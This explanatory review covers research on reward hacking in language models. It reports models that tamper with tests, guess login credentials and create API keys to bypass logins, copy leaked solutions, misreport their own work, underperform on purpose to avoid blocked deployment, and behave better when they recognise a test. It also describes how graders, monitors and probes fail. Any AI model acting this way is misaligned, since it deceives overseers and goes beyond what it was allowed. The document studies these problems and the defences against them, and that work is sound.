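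On the short Python problems, where the grader preferred either comprehensions or loops, the average gap in favour of its preference rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version trained to hack. In Kimi K2.5 it rose from 2 points to 15. The larger increase in gpt-oss-120b fits the impression Redwood's researchers already had that it had absorbed the training more deeply. Learning to tamper with tests seems to have made both models more responsive to their grader's preferences in general, even on trivial matters such as how to build a list.

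This experiment shows that hacking can lead to reward-seeking, but it doesn't test whether reward-seeking leads to hacking. In o3's run, reward-seeking grew although OpenAI observed very little successful reward hacking. A possible explanation is that working out what the grader rewards also helps a model earn reward through correct solutions when the grader is sound. A model could then become a reward-seeker without using any exploits, and might start to hack only when it met a flawed grader. If so, a low exploit rate in training would be weak evidence about how the same checkpoint would behave with a worse grader.

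### A cheaper method gave a different answer

The researchers also tried the simpler method of stating the grader's preference in the prompt, which did not show the same trend. Both checkpoints sided with the grader, but the late one did not do so consistently more than the early one. When the conflict appeared in the system or developer instructions, the early checkpoint showed the larger gaps. When it appeared in the user's message, the late checkpoint showed a larger gap for conflicts between the grader and users (69 points against 56) and about the same gap for conflicts between the grader and leadership (48 against 50). In five further prompt-based tests, each checkpoint scored higher in two, and they tied in one.

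The claim that reward-seeking grew therefore depends on which method one trusts. Both methods could detect preferences that the researchers had planted, so that check gives no reason to prefer either one. Højmark and colleagues also favour fine-tuning because it showed the increase they expected, but that match is not independent evidence for the increase.

The researchers have better arguments against relying on the prompts. The late checkpoint was generally worse than the early one at following instructions, which would weaken its response to anything in a prompt. Small changes in wording could also reverse the result. When the conflict was in the user's message, the answers of GPT-5.5, a later and fully trained OpenAI model, favored the grader by 19 and 40 points. They went slightly against the grader after the researchers added a short label that tends to make models reason about whether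 they are in a test. Some models wrote that the stated conflict looked like a trap. When a model learns a preference from thousands of documents instead, the prompt contains no such cue.

### Metagaming before and after safety training

The researchers' main explanation for the unreliable prompts is metagaming, in which a model reasons about scoring or oversight that lies outside the scenario it has been given. For example, a model asked to falsify a log might discuss how an automated judge would rate its answer. A metagaming model is not necessarily a reward-seeker, since it may consider what the grader would reward and then do something else.

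Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that this reasoning increased during the part of o3's capabilities training they studied, both on tests of conduct and on hard engineering tasks. In the log-falsification test, the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase there. The model also searched its files for a grader more often, and words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" increasingly referred to whoever or whatever might be judging it.

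How often o3's reasoning discussed being evaluated depended on its incentives. In a test where o3 learned that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, these discussions became more frequent as training went on. The increase disappeared when Schoen and Nitishinskaya changed the rule so that scoring below the threshold would block deployment. If o3 had merely learned to recognise tests, it should have recognised this one under both rules.

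Their comparison of the late checkpoint with the released o3 covers metagaming as well as misconduct, and the share of samples with metagaming changed very differently from test to test:

- On an impossible coding task, where the model could falsely claim success, it barely moved, from 62.1% to 58.3%.
- On log falsification, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and falsification itself almost disappeared.
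- On the test where a high score blocked deployment, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance rose with it.

If safety training had removed a general habit of thinking about the grader, the three numbers should have fallen together, but the number for the impossible coding task, the closest of the three to reward hacking, changed least. The large fall on log falsification is also ambiguous, because the released model may have stopped reasoning about its judge or may only have stopped writing that reasoning down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had not yet found a way to tell which.

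Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with OpenAI's coding tool and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT answers. The two figures come from different models and use different units (conversations and answers), so they do not show whether internal models metagame less than public ones.

### The toy environment

The toy environment is the artificial task in which production o3 followed reward hints less often than the late checkpoint. It removes most of these complications because there is no realistic story for the model to doubt and the researchers can change one detail at a time. The model has to output a number of one kind, odd or even, and a stray field in the prompt hints that the other kind earns reward. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* uses the term "gaming rate" for how often the model follows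 the hint.

They used this to test innocent explanations. The model did not follow the hint when the field had a name such as "cost" or "loss", and over training it increasingly followed fields named "score" or "grade". This suggests it was not just assuming that anything so conspicuous in a prompt must be there for a reason. Misunderstanding what the user wanted does not fully explain the behavior either, because the late checkpoint still followed the hint some of the time when the prompt stated that doing so would be misaligned and unwanted. It also decoded and followed a hint written in Brainfuck, a programming language designed to be nearly unreadable.

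Threats of inspection had limited effect. The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt stated that an audit was almost certain, or that a person would read the reasoning behind any violation. In some of those cases it reasoned that the threat was a bluff because nobody could review so much data.

The difference between the late checkpoint and production o3 persisted however the researchers phrased the instructions. One of them confirms in the comments below the post that safety training took place between the two versions. Something during that time, most likely the safety training, therefore made o3 follow a reward hint over a plain instruction less often.

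Why it became less willing is disputed. One commenter argues that OpenAI probably did not train o3 on puzzles like this one, so the improvement must reflect a real change and not just a better sense of when to hide the behaviour. The researcher replies that production o3 often writes at length about being in an alignment test when it declines to follow the hint, and that it still hacks in real use. The researcher has not yet tested whether those passages cause the refusals, for instance by removing them and letting the model continue. Both explanations could be partly right, since the same training could reduce reward-seeking and teach the model to spot tests.

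Contrastive fine-tuning might help settle this, because it measures what a model does rather than what it writes about its grader. The original gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI has released, still favoured its grader by 33 points on that measure, so a public model can be reward-seeking to some degree. Højmark and colleagues did not apply the method to production o3, and their results do not show how much of the late checkpoint's reward-seeking remained in the released model.

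## Behaviour that changes when a model thinks it is graded or tested

A model that acts on what it believes its grader rewards may act differently when it believes there is no grader. It could then reward hack more in training than in use, even if its weights are the same. Researchers look for grader awareness, which means signs in a model's words or internal activity that it represents being graded. They also look for evaluation awareness, which means a model's recognition that it may be in a test rather than in real use. A model could have grader awareness without evaluation awareness, for instance if it assumed that someone scores everything it writes.

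A model can also exploit loopholes more often in training than in use because more of its training tasks contain them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a developer's training tasks contain a loophole but only 1% of its users' jobs do, and that the model takes 20% of the loopholes it meets. It will exploit loopholes in 10% of training tasks and 0.2% of jobs, a fifty-fold difference, even if it cannot tell training from use. If it can, and takes only 5% of the loopholes it meets in use, the rate in use falls to 0.05%. To show that recognising the setting matters, researchers have to keep the tasks the same and change what the model believes about them.

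### Loopholes in Anthropic's training tasks

Anthropic sampled transcripts from Mythos 5's training and found both loopholes and signs that the model was thinking about its grader. Tools built on two older Claude models summarised the transcripts and scored each summary for surprising or worrying behaviour, and researchers reviewed the summaries and related transcripts. The model sometimes found reference solutions in build caches (files left over from compiling a program). It sometimes submitted an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong, based on an assumption about what the grader would accept. At other times it invented a missing input instead of reporting the gap. Anthropic found no sign of an unexpected goal behind this behaviour, and no clear case of deception that did not at least roughly serve the task.

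In some long episodes, the model's written reasoning became unreadable. The worst case was a card puzzle near the end of training, where the text drifted into invented jargon, odd punctuation and skull emojis. Nobody can tell from such a passage what the model believed about its grader.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic published rates from automated classifiers, along with rates for earlier Claude models during their own training:

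| What the classifier flags | Mythos 5.1 | Other recent Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating that earned reward, on a large family of coding tasks | about 0.06% | 0.12–0.44% |
| Attempts to cheat, on tasks shared with the most recent models | about 20% | up to about 28% |
| False reports of its own work, on shared tasks | 0.18% | 0.16–0.59% |
| Misuse of passwords and other credentials, on long-standing tasks | none | under 0.01% |

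The first two rows cover different sets of tasks, so dividing one by the other does not give the share of attempts that succeed. The classifiers for false reports and credentials flag only clear-cut cases.

The credentials row depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Over Mythos 5.1's full training mix, which includes newer environments (tasks packaged with a simulated computer and a grader), the classifier flagged 0.43% of episodes, including attempts that the model later abandoned. A flaw in the tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen probably explains at least part of this. A small share of them opened at a login page without giving the model a password. Training then favoured episodes in which it guessed common combinations such as "admin" and "admin123". In more extreme cases, the model created new API keys (codes that give a program access to a service) to get round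 the login.

Anthropic then built a test from simulated computers that had not shown this flaw in training. All the production Claude models it tested tried to guess credentials in every run, and Mythos 5.1 went on to a more serious hack in around 20% of runs. On a second set of new tasks, where the exploits included searching for answer files and tampering with the simulated computer, Mythos 5.1's rate was around 15%. Since older models guessed credentials just as often, we cannot tell from the first test how much this training run contributed to the behaviour. But both tests show that the model also behaves this way outside the tasks that rewarded it. An audit later found that around half of the computer-use environments rewarded hacking or made it possible.

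In internal use, Anthropic's monitoring found the same model getting round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. The rate in training was much higher, but it was measured per episode, and an episode can contain many completions, each of which is a single response. The model also probably had fewer opportunities in internal use, since few employees are likely to ask a model to use an account without giving it the password. It is therefore unclear from these counts whether the model's behaviour changed or only its opportunities did.

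### Reading grader awareness from activations

Anthropic tried to measure Mythos 5's recognition of its grader directly. Its researchers used coding tasks from training and a version of the model that differs from the released one. Anthropic warns that these differences could lead to significantly different results.

The researchers worked mainly from activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token. They used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns the activations at one token into a short English description. They generated descriptions for 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript and checked whether any referred to grading. A Claude model then read those descriptions alongside a summary of the task and the surrounding text. It classified the awareness as "nominal" if the model being studied only registered that a grader exists,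 and "exploitative" if it considered how the grader would interpret its actions.

In one transcript from Anthropic's wider monitoring of Mythos 5, a coding agent was working on a project whose history contained the finished solution, and nothing in the task forbade looking at it. The model used the solution and justified its choice as ordinary engineering. As it did so, the tool described the model's activations as "reasoning that must appear as 'good engineering practice' not just 'matching the grader'". The model's final message to the user did not mention the solution or its source.

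Most of the awareness was nominal, and the model almost never put any of it into words. Anthropic had sorted its coding environments by their risk of "grader hacking", meaning the exploitation of graders that are themselves AI models. Grader awareness was considerably more common in the high-risk environments, and exploitative awareness appeared almost only there. If the model simply assumed that someone was always scoring it, its awareness should have been more even across the environments. However, Anthropic sorted the environments partly by their prompts, so the model may have been reacting to artificial-looking prompts rather than to weaknesses in the graders.

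Natural language autoencoders can also invent things. As a check, the researchers built probes, which measure how far a set of activations points in a chosen direction. They recorded the activations at the end of the phrase "The Assistant is writing code:" and at the end of longer versions that mentioned a training episode, grading, or a style that exploits an AI judge. The difference between the two gives a direction v. For a token with activations a, and average activations m across all the tokens they collected, the score is the cosine of the angle between a − m and v:

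```
score = (a − m) · v / (|a − m| × |v|)
```

The score is 1 if the activations differ from the average in exactly the direction of "being graded", and about 0 if the difference is unrelated to that direction. Scores were higher in the high-risk environments and, within those, higher for transcripts that the first method had flagged. The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler features, but could not find grader awareness this way. They suspect the concept is too complex for the features they had. The agreement between the first two methods makes it less likely that the pattern is an artifact of the language tool, but it does not show that the model acts on its awareness.

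Both nominal and exploitative awareness increased in the high-risk environments between earlier and later training snapshots, with nominal awareness increasing more. A separate monitor checked only the model's written reasoning for references to guidelines or instructions that the task did not contain. It flagged far fewer episodes, but its rate also rose. Anthropic concludes that its training encouraged grader awareness, but is not confident that this awareness developed the same way in the final Mythos 5.

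### Suppressing grader awareness

To find out whether the awareness affected behaviour, the researchers steered the model by subtracting a small amount of a "being graded" direction from its activations at every layer as it wrote. They did this with three such directions and with a control direction taken from two sentences about a train arriving at and leaving a station. They kept the steering weak enough that output quality barely changed.

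Anthropic counted three habits in the model's messages to users: presenting minor decisions as judgement calls, drawing attention to its good conduct, and saying that it had followed the instructions. In a random sample of the high-risk environments, suppressing grader awareness made these habits less common. The suppression also lowered the reward the model earned for its conduct, and the drop was largest when it used the direction taken from the phrase about a style that exploits an AI judge. This is good evidence that the model had learned to write partly for its grader.

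Steering mainly changed how the model presented its work. The researchers did not measure other effects systematically, but they saw little change in the content or implementation of its solutions. In the leap-year example, steering might remove a sentence assuring the user that the model had followed every instruction, but the experiment does not show that it would remove the special case for February 2024.

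Anthropic sees two possible dangers in grader awareness. First, behaviour rewarded in training may not carry over to use, because the model ties it to the presence of a grader. The steering results are some evidence of this. Second, the model may learn a general tendency to exploit whatever defines success. Anthropic saw no serious increase in misaligned behaviour when it suppressed grader awareness, but it did not test the second danger directly. That would require steering the model towards grader awareness and checking whether it exploits more.

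### Making training look like real use

The researchers also looked for grader awareness in transcripts of the model's coding work inside Anthropic and found little. The model therefore responded to some difference between its training tasks and everyday work, but the two differ in many ways, including what people ask for and how they ask.

The researchers made training prompts look more like real use by rewriting the user's request and swapping in parts of the software that surrounds the model when people use it. The three habits became less common and the training reward fell, as they had with steering. But grader awareness, as measured by the language tool, fell only modestly. If awareness alone had produced the habits, it should have fallen further. Other features of a training prompt must also trigger the habits, such as a style of request the model has learned to answer in a particular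 way.

This experiment comes closest to showing that identical weights act differently in training and in use, because the researchers changed only the prompt's appearance and setting. The change in behaviour was again in the style of the model's messages. A similar test on tasks with a known loophole, counting exploits before and after editing the prompts, would provide better evidence about reward hacking.

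### Grader awareness in writing

Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5.1 mentioned a grader in its written output, including its reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 read transcripts from reinforcement learning and flagged those in which the model reasoned about a grader or a reward, unless the prompt had already mentioned one. At the start of the run, it flagged most of the longer agentic coding episodes, in which the model works through many steps with tools, and the rate stayed fairly constant after that. Anthropic reported longer and shorter episodes separately because the longer ones contained more mentions of graders and episode lengths changed during training.

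The earlier Claude Opus 5 mentioned graders about as often in 16 coding environments that Anthropic had chosen for their high rates of such mentions. The rate was around 5% at the end of training in environments that train alignment and helpful, honest and harmless conduct. Anthropic considers grader awareness more worrying there because it could undermine the company's oversight of the model. Anthropic thinks most flagged episodes do not involve an exploit. In one flagged episode, the model mentioned a "grader" twice while working on a mathematics problem.

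Grader awareness rose in the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic studied but stayed level in Mythos 5.1. These findings may be compatible, because the Mythos 5 study mostly measured awareness that the model never wrote down, and the increase occurred mainly in environments at high risk of grader hacking. The Mythos 5.1 figures also combine each sixth of the run into one point, which could hide a quick increase in the first steps. Alternatively, Mythos 5.1 may already have had this awareness when the run began.

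A model could have learned about graders from its pretraining text. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, points out that Mythos 5.2 has reasoned in detail about how GRPO reinforces different behaviours. Cam proposes that developers remove information about specific training environments, tests and oversight methods from pretraining data, to make such reasoning less useful to the model. Cam says the case for this rests heavily on intuition and conceptual argument, and that experiments are still under way.

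A model's beliefs about its grader can affect the answer it gives, not just how it presents that answer. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes a training task in which Fable 5.2 knew that the published answer was wrong but suspected that the answer key would still reward it. The model worked out that training would penalise the honest answer relative to the published one. The paper presents the episode as deliberate score-seeking, but a single episode doesn't show how often this happens.

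### Telling Fable 5.2 that it is in a benchmark

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Two days later, peralice (2026) published *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, which describes a simple test of whether the model cheats less when told it is being tested. The test used a honeypot, a task with a deliberate opportunity to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with the extra line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

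| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, which cut its odds of cheating by a factor of almost seven. Fable 5.1's odds fell by a factor of about 1.2. In a post four days earlier, peralice had reported that models often keep cheating even when a test is obvious, and Fable 5.2 seemed to be the first model to behave differently.

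The comparison covers only two models, one honeypot and one wording. Because the runs were expensive, peralice used only the most revealing prompt change from the earlier post. Fable 5.2 was known to cheat on this honeypot but rarely cheated on most of the others in the same benchmark, so 34% is not its typical rate. peralice describes the work as a couple of days' research and "very tentative". The post's original title called the model "Very, Very Paranoid", but peralice changed it after becoming somewhat less sure that this was true, and referred readers to a comment by Tim Hua.

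The drop from 34% to 7% could have occurred because the added line clarified the task, rather than because the model behaves well when it is being watched. The line describes the benchmark as a measure of behaviour, so a model that had taken the task to be about getting the best result might reasonably conclude that the shortcut was unwelcome. A line describing a speed benchmark would help separate these explanations, because it would reveal the test without suggesting that conduct matters.

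Clarifying the task greatly changed how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra behaved in a chess test. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated a test in which the model is told in the prompt that it is being evaluated on its ability to play chess, but has access to a strong chess program. Astra used the program in all 20 attempts and never disclosed this in its final output. Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a file defining them as what the model can work out for itself. Astra read the file in all five attempts that followed and never used the program.

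Both of Hoang's prompts mentioned an evaluation, so that mention cannot explain the change in Astra's behaviour. Five attempts are too few to estimate a precise rate, since a model that still cheated 45% of the time would have about a 5% chance of five honest runs. The definition may also have made Astra more suspicious of a trap, but the simplest explanation is that Astra understood what the evaluator wanted. A similar effect may explain part of the drop in Fable 5.2.

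### Two readings of a falling test score

When a new model cheats less on a test than the previous one, it may have become less inclined to exploit, or it may have become better at recognising tests. Let s be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, a its exploit rate in those runs, and b its exploit rate in the rest. Then:

```
test score = s × a + (1 − s) × b
```

Suppose an old model recognises 20% of test runs as tests, and exploits the grader in 5% of those and 50% of the rest. It then exploits the grader in 41% of all test runs. A new model with the same habits that recognises 80% of test runs would have a rate of 14%. So would a new model that still recognises only 20% but exploits the grader in about 16% of the runs it does not recognise. In use, the first new model would exploit about three times as often as the second when it had the chance.

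Without the added line, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs and Fable 5.1 in 57%, but the same calculation shows that this difference may not be a real improvement. Suppose that the line makes Fable 5.2 treat every run as a test, and that it cheats in 7% of the runs it treats as tests. If it never recognises the honeypot without the line, the improvement is real. If it recognises it in 46% of runs, it must cheat in 57% of the others, the same as Fable 5.1's overall rate. Both cases fit the two test scores, so telling them apart requires a separate estimate of how often the model recognises the honeypot without the line.

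A closer look at the transcripts gave peralice some support for the second reading, although Fable 5.2's low scores on the wider benchmark had at first suggested that Anthropic might have solved straightforward reward hacking. In a few runs marked as cheating, the model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference changed what the solution did. These runs had first looked like grader errors because the model's account of its solutions seemed honest. For comparison, peralice used an ordinary coding benchmark task that had exploitable flaws but was not a honeypot. On that task, Fable 5.2 did an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the test measured. Peralice concluded that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Claude Opus 5.5. That is a broad conclusion from so little testing, but it is what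 one would expect if the model had mainly become better at spotting honeypots.

Anthropic's most direct evidence comes from suppressing evaluation awareness in Mythos 5. It used 200 scenarios from its automated audit, in which one model probes another's conduct, and favoured those where Mythos 5 often mentioned being tested. The steering worked as it had for grader awareness, again with controls such as the sentences about trains, but the three directions now stood for different ideas:

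- One contrasted being tested with having an ordinary conversation. Suppressing it had no effect beyond the noise in the controls.
- Another contrasted being monitored with not being monitored. Suppressing it increased misaligned behaviour but did not significantly reduce what the model wrote about being tested.
- The last contrasted agents that behave differently when observed with agents that do not. Suppressing it clearly reduced mentions of testing and increased misaligned behaviour.

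Some of Mythos 5's good conduct under test therefore seems to depend on recognising the test. The increase in misconduct was modest, and Anthropic infers that evaluation awareness is probably not hiding severe misalignment in settings like the ones it tested. The largest changes were in accepting authorisation claims the model could not verify and in bypassing steps that required approval. In the transcripts that changed most, the model often noticed a problem while reasoning but went ahead anyway. Anthropic suggests that evaluation awareness may do more to make a model act on a concern than to help it notice one.

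These results are weaker evidence about reward hacking because the audit scored broad misconduct, not exploits of a coding grader. Some control directions raised misaligned behaviour by a similar amount, so part of the increase may come from disturbing the model in any way. However, weak steering may understate the influence of the model's awareness by leaving much of it in place.

This awareness is also hard to measure. Anthropic compared probes, the language tool, and a follow-up question asking Mythos 5 how likely it was that a transcript came from a test. All three separated audit scenarios from real use, but their rankings of which scenarios looked most like tests agreed only weakly. Scenarios built from employees' real coding sessions aroused the least suspicion. On the probes, they looked much like real use, but the other two measures still distinguished them. More contrived scenarios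 aroused more suspicion on every measure. A developer therefore cannot simply use one estimate of s to correct a test score.

Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. In transcripts that Anthropic examined with the language tool, mostly from an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1, the model sometimes appeared to recognise a test and take the unauthorised action anyway. A model that decides its surroundings are simulated may take more risks because it thinks nothing real is at stake. In scenarios of this kind in Anthropic's audit, Mythos 5.1 was significantly less likely than Mythos 5 to do harm. In the formula, a can be higher than b, and a test would then overstate how often the model misbehaves in use.

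*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that 43% of audit transcripts from Mythos 5.2, the newest model, scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A score of 6 or more means that the model's internal activity linked a suspicion that it was being tested to a concrete choice, but cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of which way those choices went or how much difference they made.

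## Removing exploits while reinforcement learning is under way

A training team can keep reinforcement learning from strengthening an exploit by closing the loophole, starting from a model that is less likely to try the exploit, or withholding the reward. It can also keep the reward but change the prompt so that the model generalizes less from the exploit. Each method requires the team to know something about the exploits, and each fails differently, so developers tend to use several at once.

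### Repairing the environments

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, is one of the most detailed public accounts of removing exploits during training. It describes a reinforcement learning run for two models, the larger with about a trillion parameters, in which coding made up 68% of the tasks. Many of these tasks came from old bug reports, so an official fix already existed, and the models searched for it. On a task to fix a bug in pytest, a testing tool, a model installed a newer release of pytest and read the repaired code. On other tasks, it downloaded the corrected file from the project's public repository or read the history of the original bug report.

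Preparing a task can also leak its solution. Building the project with the official fix in place can leave compiled files, logs and cached copies that reveal the fix. Xiaomi deleted these and removed all later versions from each project's history. It also restricted network access, kept the third-party packages that each project needs to build offline, and told the model not to fetch existing solutions.

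Xiaomi then used an AI "hack agent" to search the cleaned tasks for new exploits, starting from those found in early experiments. The agent found many that the cleanup had missed and that Xiaomi had not seen in training. Xiaomi closed them and ran the agent again, and it found more. Xiaomi repeated this until the agent could no longer exploit any of the environments, though the tasks may still have had flaws that this agent could not find.

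Xiaomi therefore kept auditing the model's attempts during the run. On most of the coding tasks, another model compared the attempts at each task and set an attempt's reward to zero if it found evidence that the attempt used a leaked or outside answer. Confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the run for both models being trained. Each training step had about 25,000 attempts, so 2% would be about 500 exploits per step.

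Xiaomi gives no exploit rate for a run without these defences, so we can't tell from the 2% how much they helped. The closest comparison is with coding runs without the second model's grading. In those runs, Xiaomi's auditors saw more and more workarounds meant to get past the tests, such as relaxed validation and configuration changes that served only the evaluation.

Leaks of this kind are common. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes a model that copied a missing function from a build folder. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which reports an audit of public training environments, found 60 environments that showed the model some form of the reference answer, most often in feedback or error messages. In 519 of 2,698 MiMo coding tasks, the code the model was asked to write was still on the project's main branch, though these public tasks may differ from the ones in Xiaomi's own run. Removing the history is not enough.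 After the auditors cleaned the history of another task collection, the model still fetched the project or its fix from the internet in 24 of 66 sessions. The auditors could not always cut off the network, because some tasks need it during set-up.

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, audited 1,968 tasks from five public benchmarks and found that leading models could exploit 323 of them (16%) given only the task description. They automated the cycle of attacking graders and repairing them. A follow-up, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), found that repeated rounds uncovered flaws that a single round missed, and that weaker models could harden a grader against stronger ones. The second finding matters to a developer training its most capable model yet, because it has no stronger model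 to attack the grader with. The researchers had not yet tried the hardened graders in reinforcement learning.

### Loopholes that appear during training

Repairs made before training cover only the exploits that people can find by then. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this limit in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, a study from the Chinese company Tencent. They trained a small Qwen model on 256 coding projects with eight kinds of loophole. Without any intervention, 36.9% of the model's attempts over the training run were exploits.

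An AI repair agent that went through the 256 projects one by one before training fixed only nine, and the exploit rate was 37.2%. When the researchers also copied each fix to similar projects, they secured 192 and the rate fell to 0.05%. Closing most of the loopholes was enough to keep exploits rare during the 160-step run, even though the other 64 projects were still exploitable.

The researchers' own method continues the repairs during training. A detector checks passing attempts for signs such as edited tests or unauthorised reading of files. When it flags one, the attempt keeps its reward, and the repair agent proposes a change to the environment. The change takes effect only if it passes three checks:

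- The task description and the existing tests are intact.
- The exploit now fails.
- Known good solutions still pass.

The last two checks protect against false alarms. If the detector flags a sound solution by mistake, a repair that blocks it should also block the other good solutions, so the software rejects the repair. It did so in all 448 false alarms. With this method the exploit rate was 0.06%, and copying 11 original repairs to similar projects was enough to secure all 256 projects.

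In some environments, the fault is in the tests, as in the leap-year example, so there is nothing to lock down. Lu and colleagues built 32 such projects with only two or three test cases each. In one task, the correct answer was 1 for both tested inputs, 3 and 7. The model's solution returned 1 for every number that is one less than a power of two, which is wrong for 15. To find such shortcuts, the researchers ran several passing solutions on new inputs and looked for disagreement. On the leap-year task, running both repairs on February 2028 would expose the special case. Adding tests where solutions disagreed cut exploits on these projects from 22.3% to 2.1%.

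Repair has less effect on a model that looks for answers outside the task. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) analyses attempts by one of its models after the team had cleaned project histories and cut network access wherever a task did not need it. Attempts that searched the history passed 57% of the time, slightly below the average of 60%, so searching it no longer gave an advantage. Attempts that retrieved a copy of the solution by other means made up only 4% of the total, but they passed 72% of the time, so training would still favour them.

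### Cleaning the examples a model imitates first

Before reinforcement learning, a model is trained to imitate examples that often come from another model, and developers commonly keep only the examples that pass the tests. This filter does not remove exploits, because exploits also pass the tests.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Countdown-Code* with an arithmetic game. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test. The model can edit both, so it can solve the puzzle, change the target, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. The researchers can check the arithmetic separately, so they know the true success rate as well as the score.

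The researchers collected about 16,000 examples from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were exploits that o4-mini produced unprompted when it could not find a solution. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to exploit the test when trained with reinforcement learning alone. After it had first been trained to imitate the o4-mini examples, the same reinforcement learning raised its exploit rate to over 96%. When the researchers removed the exploits from the examples and repeated the run, the rate stayed near zero and the model truly solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any method they tried.

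Filtering needs a reliable check of each example, but only once and before training, so it takes less work than checking every attempt during a run. Its effect depends on the model. Two of the eight models in the study learned to exploit the game through reinforcement learning alone, so clean examples would not have been enough to prevent it. Llama 3.1 8B hardly exploited the game even after imitating the tainted examples.

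Xiaomi turned cases in which its model had cheated into training data. It had the model reflect on its faulty reasoning, revise that step and continue from the task description. The company added these corrected examples to mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Xiaomi reports that they improved the model's alignment but gives no figures.

### Penalising flagged attempts

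During reinforcement learning, a team can use a monitor to look for exploits and reduce the reward of any attempt it flags. Khalifa and colleagues set the reward at 1 for a sound solution, 0 for a failure and 1 − p for an exploit, where p was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. All three penalties brought exploitation of the arithmetic game below 20%, and larger penalties worked better. Unlike instructions not to cheat, the penalties let the model keep improving at the puzzles.

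The benefit carried over to other tasks. The researchers tested the trained model on two sets of ordinary programming problems and measured the share of passing solutions that an AI judge confirmed as exploits. As the penalty increased, this share fell from 0.38 to 0.15 on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and from 0.14 to 0.03 on harder LeetCode problems. The HumanEval share had been only 0.03 before this training, so the penalties reversed most but not all of the increase.

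This may be because an exploit still earns more than a failure under these penalties. Under GRPO, this matters most when no attempt succeeds honestly. In a group of eight with one exploit and seven failures, the exploit's advantage is about +2.5 whether it earns 1 or 0.25, because the software divides by the group's standard deviation, which shrinks in proportion to the reward. If one of the seven failures were a sound solution, the penalty would cut the exploit's advantage from +1.6 to about +0.3. A partial penalty therefore does little on the hardest tasks, where honest solutions are rarest. Setting the reward to zero, as Xiaomi does, avoids this problem if the monitor catches the exploit.

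Monitors also make mistakes. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small Qwen model on LeetCode problems with the loophole that Deng and colleagues used, in which the model can supply its own `run_tests()` function. Correct code earns 3.0 and code that compiles earns another 0.5. Suppose the monitor is right 90% of the time and a flag costs 3.0. If s is the share of problems the model can solve honestly, the average rewards are:

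```
exploit:         0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8
honest attempt:  s × 3.2 + (1 − s) × 0.2
```

Once the monitor's false alarms are counted, an honest attempt receives an average reward of 3.2 if the answer is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. A model that succeeds 35% of the time therefore averages about 1.25 per honest attempt, which is more than it would get from the exploit. If it succeeds less than 20% of the time, the exploit yields a higher average reward, even though the monitor catches nine in ten exploit attempts.

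This may help explain why training on easier problems led to less reward hacking. Every unmonitored run on the standard problems, 20% of which the model could initially solve, ended in reward hacking. On an easier set, where the model initially solved 49%, only 60% of runs did, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average.

### Penalties or screening

A team can also discard the flagged attempts so that the model learns nothing from them, a method called screening. An earlier round of the same coding experiment, in December 2025, compared penalties with screening, using monitors of different accuracy and three training runs for each setting. Without intervention, the trained model exploited the loophole in 79% of its answers. With a perfect monitor, penalties reduced this to about zero and screening to 0.9%. Screening did slightly worse because it removed full exploits but did not discourage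 related habits, such as writing a test function next to a correct solution.

The researchers then lowered the perfect monitor's accuracy to 90% and 70% by flipping some of its verdicts at random. Penalties still suppressed hacking better than screening, but they reduced the model's coding skill more. A false alarm teaches a penalized model to avoid good code, while under screening it only wastes an attempt. Across all the monitors, at equal accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with penalties. With a weak AI judge as the monitor, two of the three screening runs ended in hacking, while the penalty still gave some protection.

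In the most encouraging result of 2025, a penalty based on a probe of the model's activations prevented hacking in all three runs, even though the probe was only about 80% accurate during training. That probe had been trained on examples of the same exploit it was meant to detect. In 2026, Wong and colleagues tested a probe trained on other data, with ten runs for each setting, and most runs still ended in hacking, as did most runs with an AI judge. When they trained a probe on exploits from three earlier runs, it worked well. A probe can thus be a good defence against an exploit that a team has already seen, but it is less useful against unfamiliar ones.

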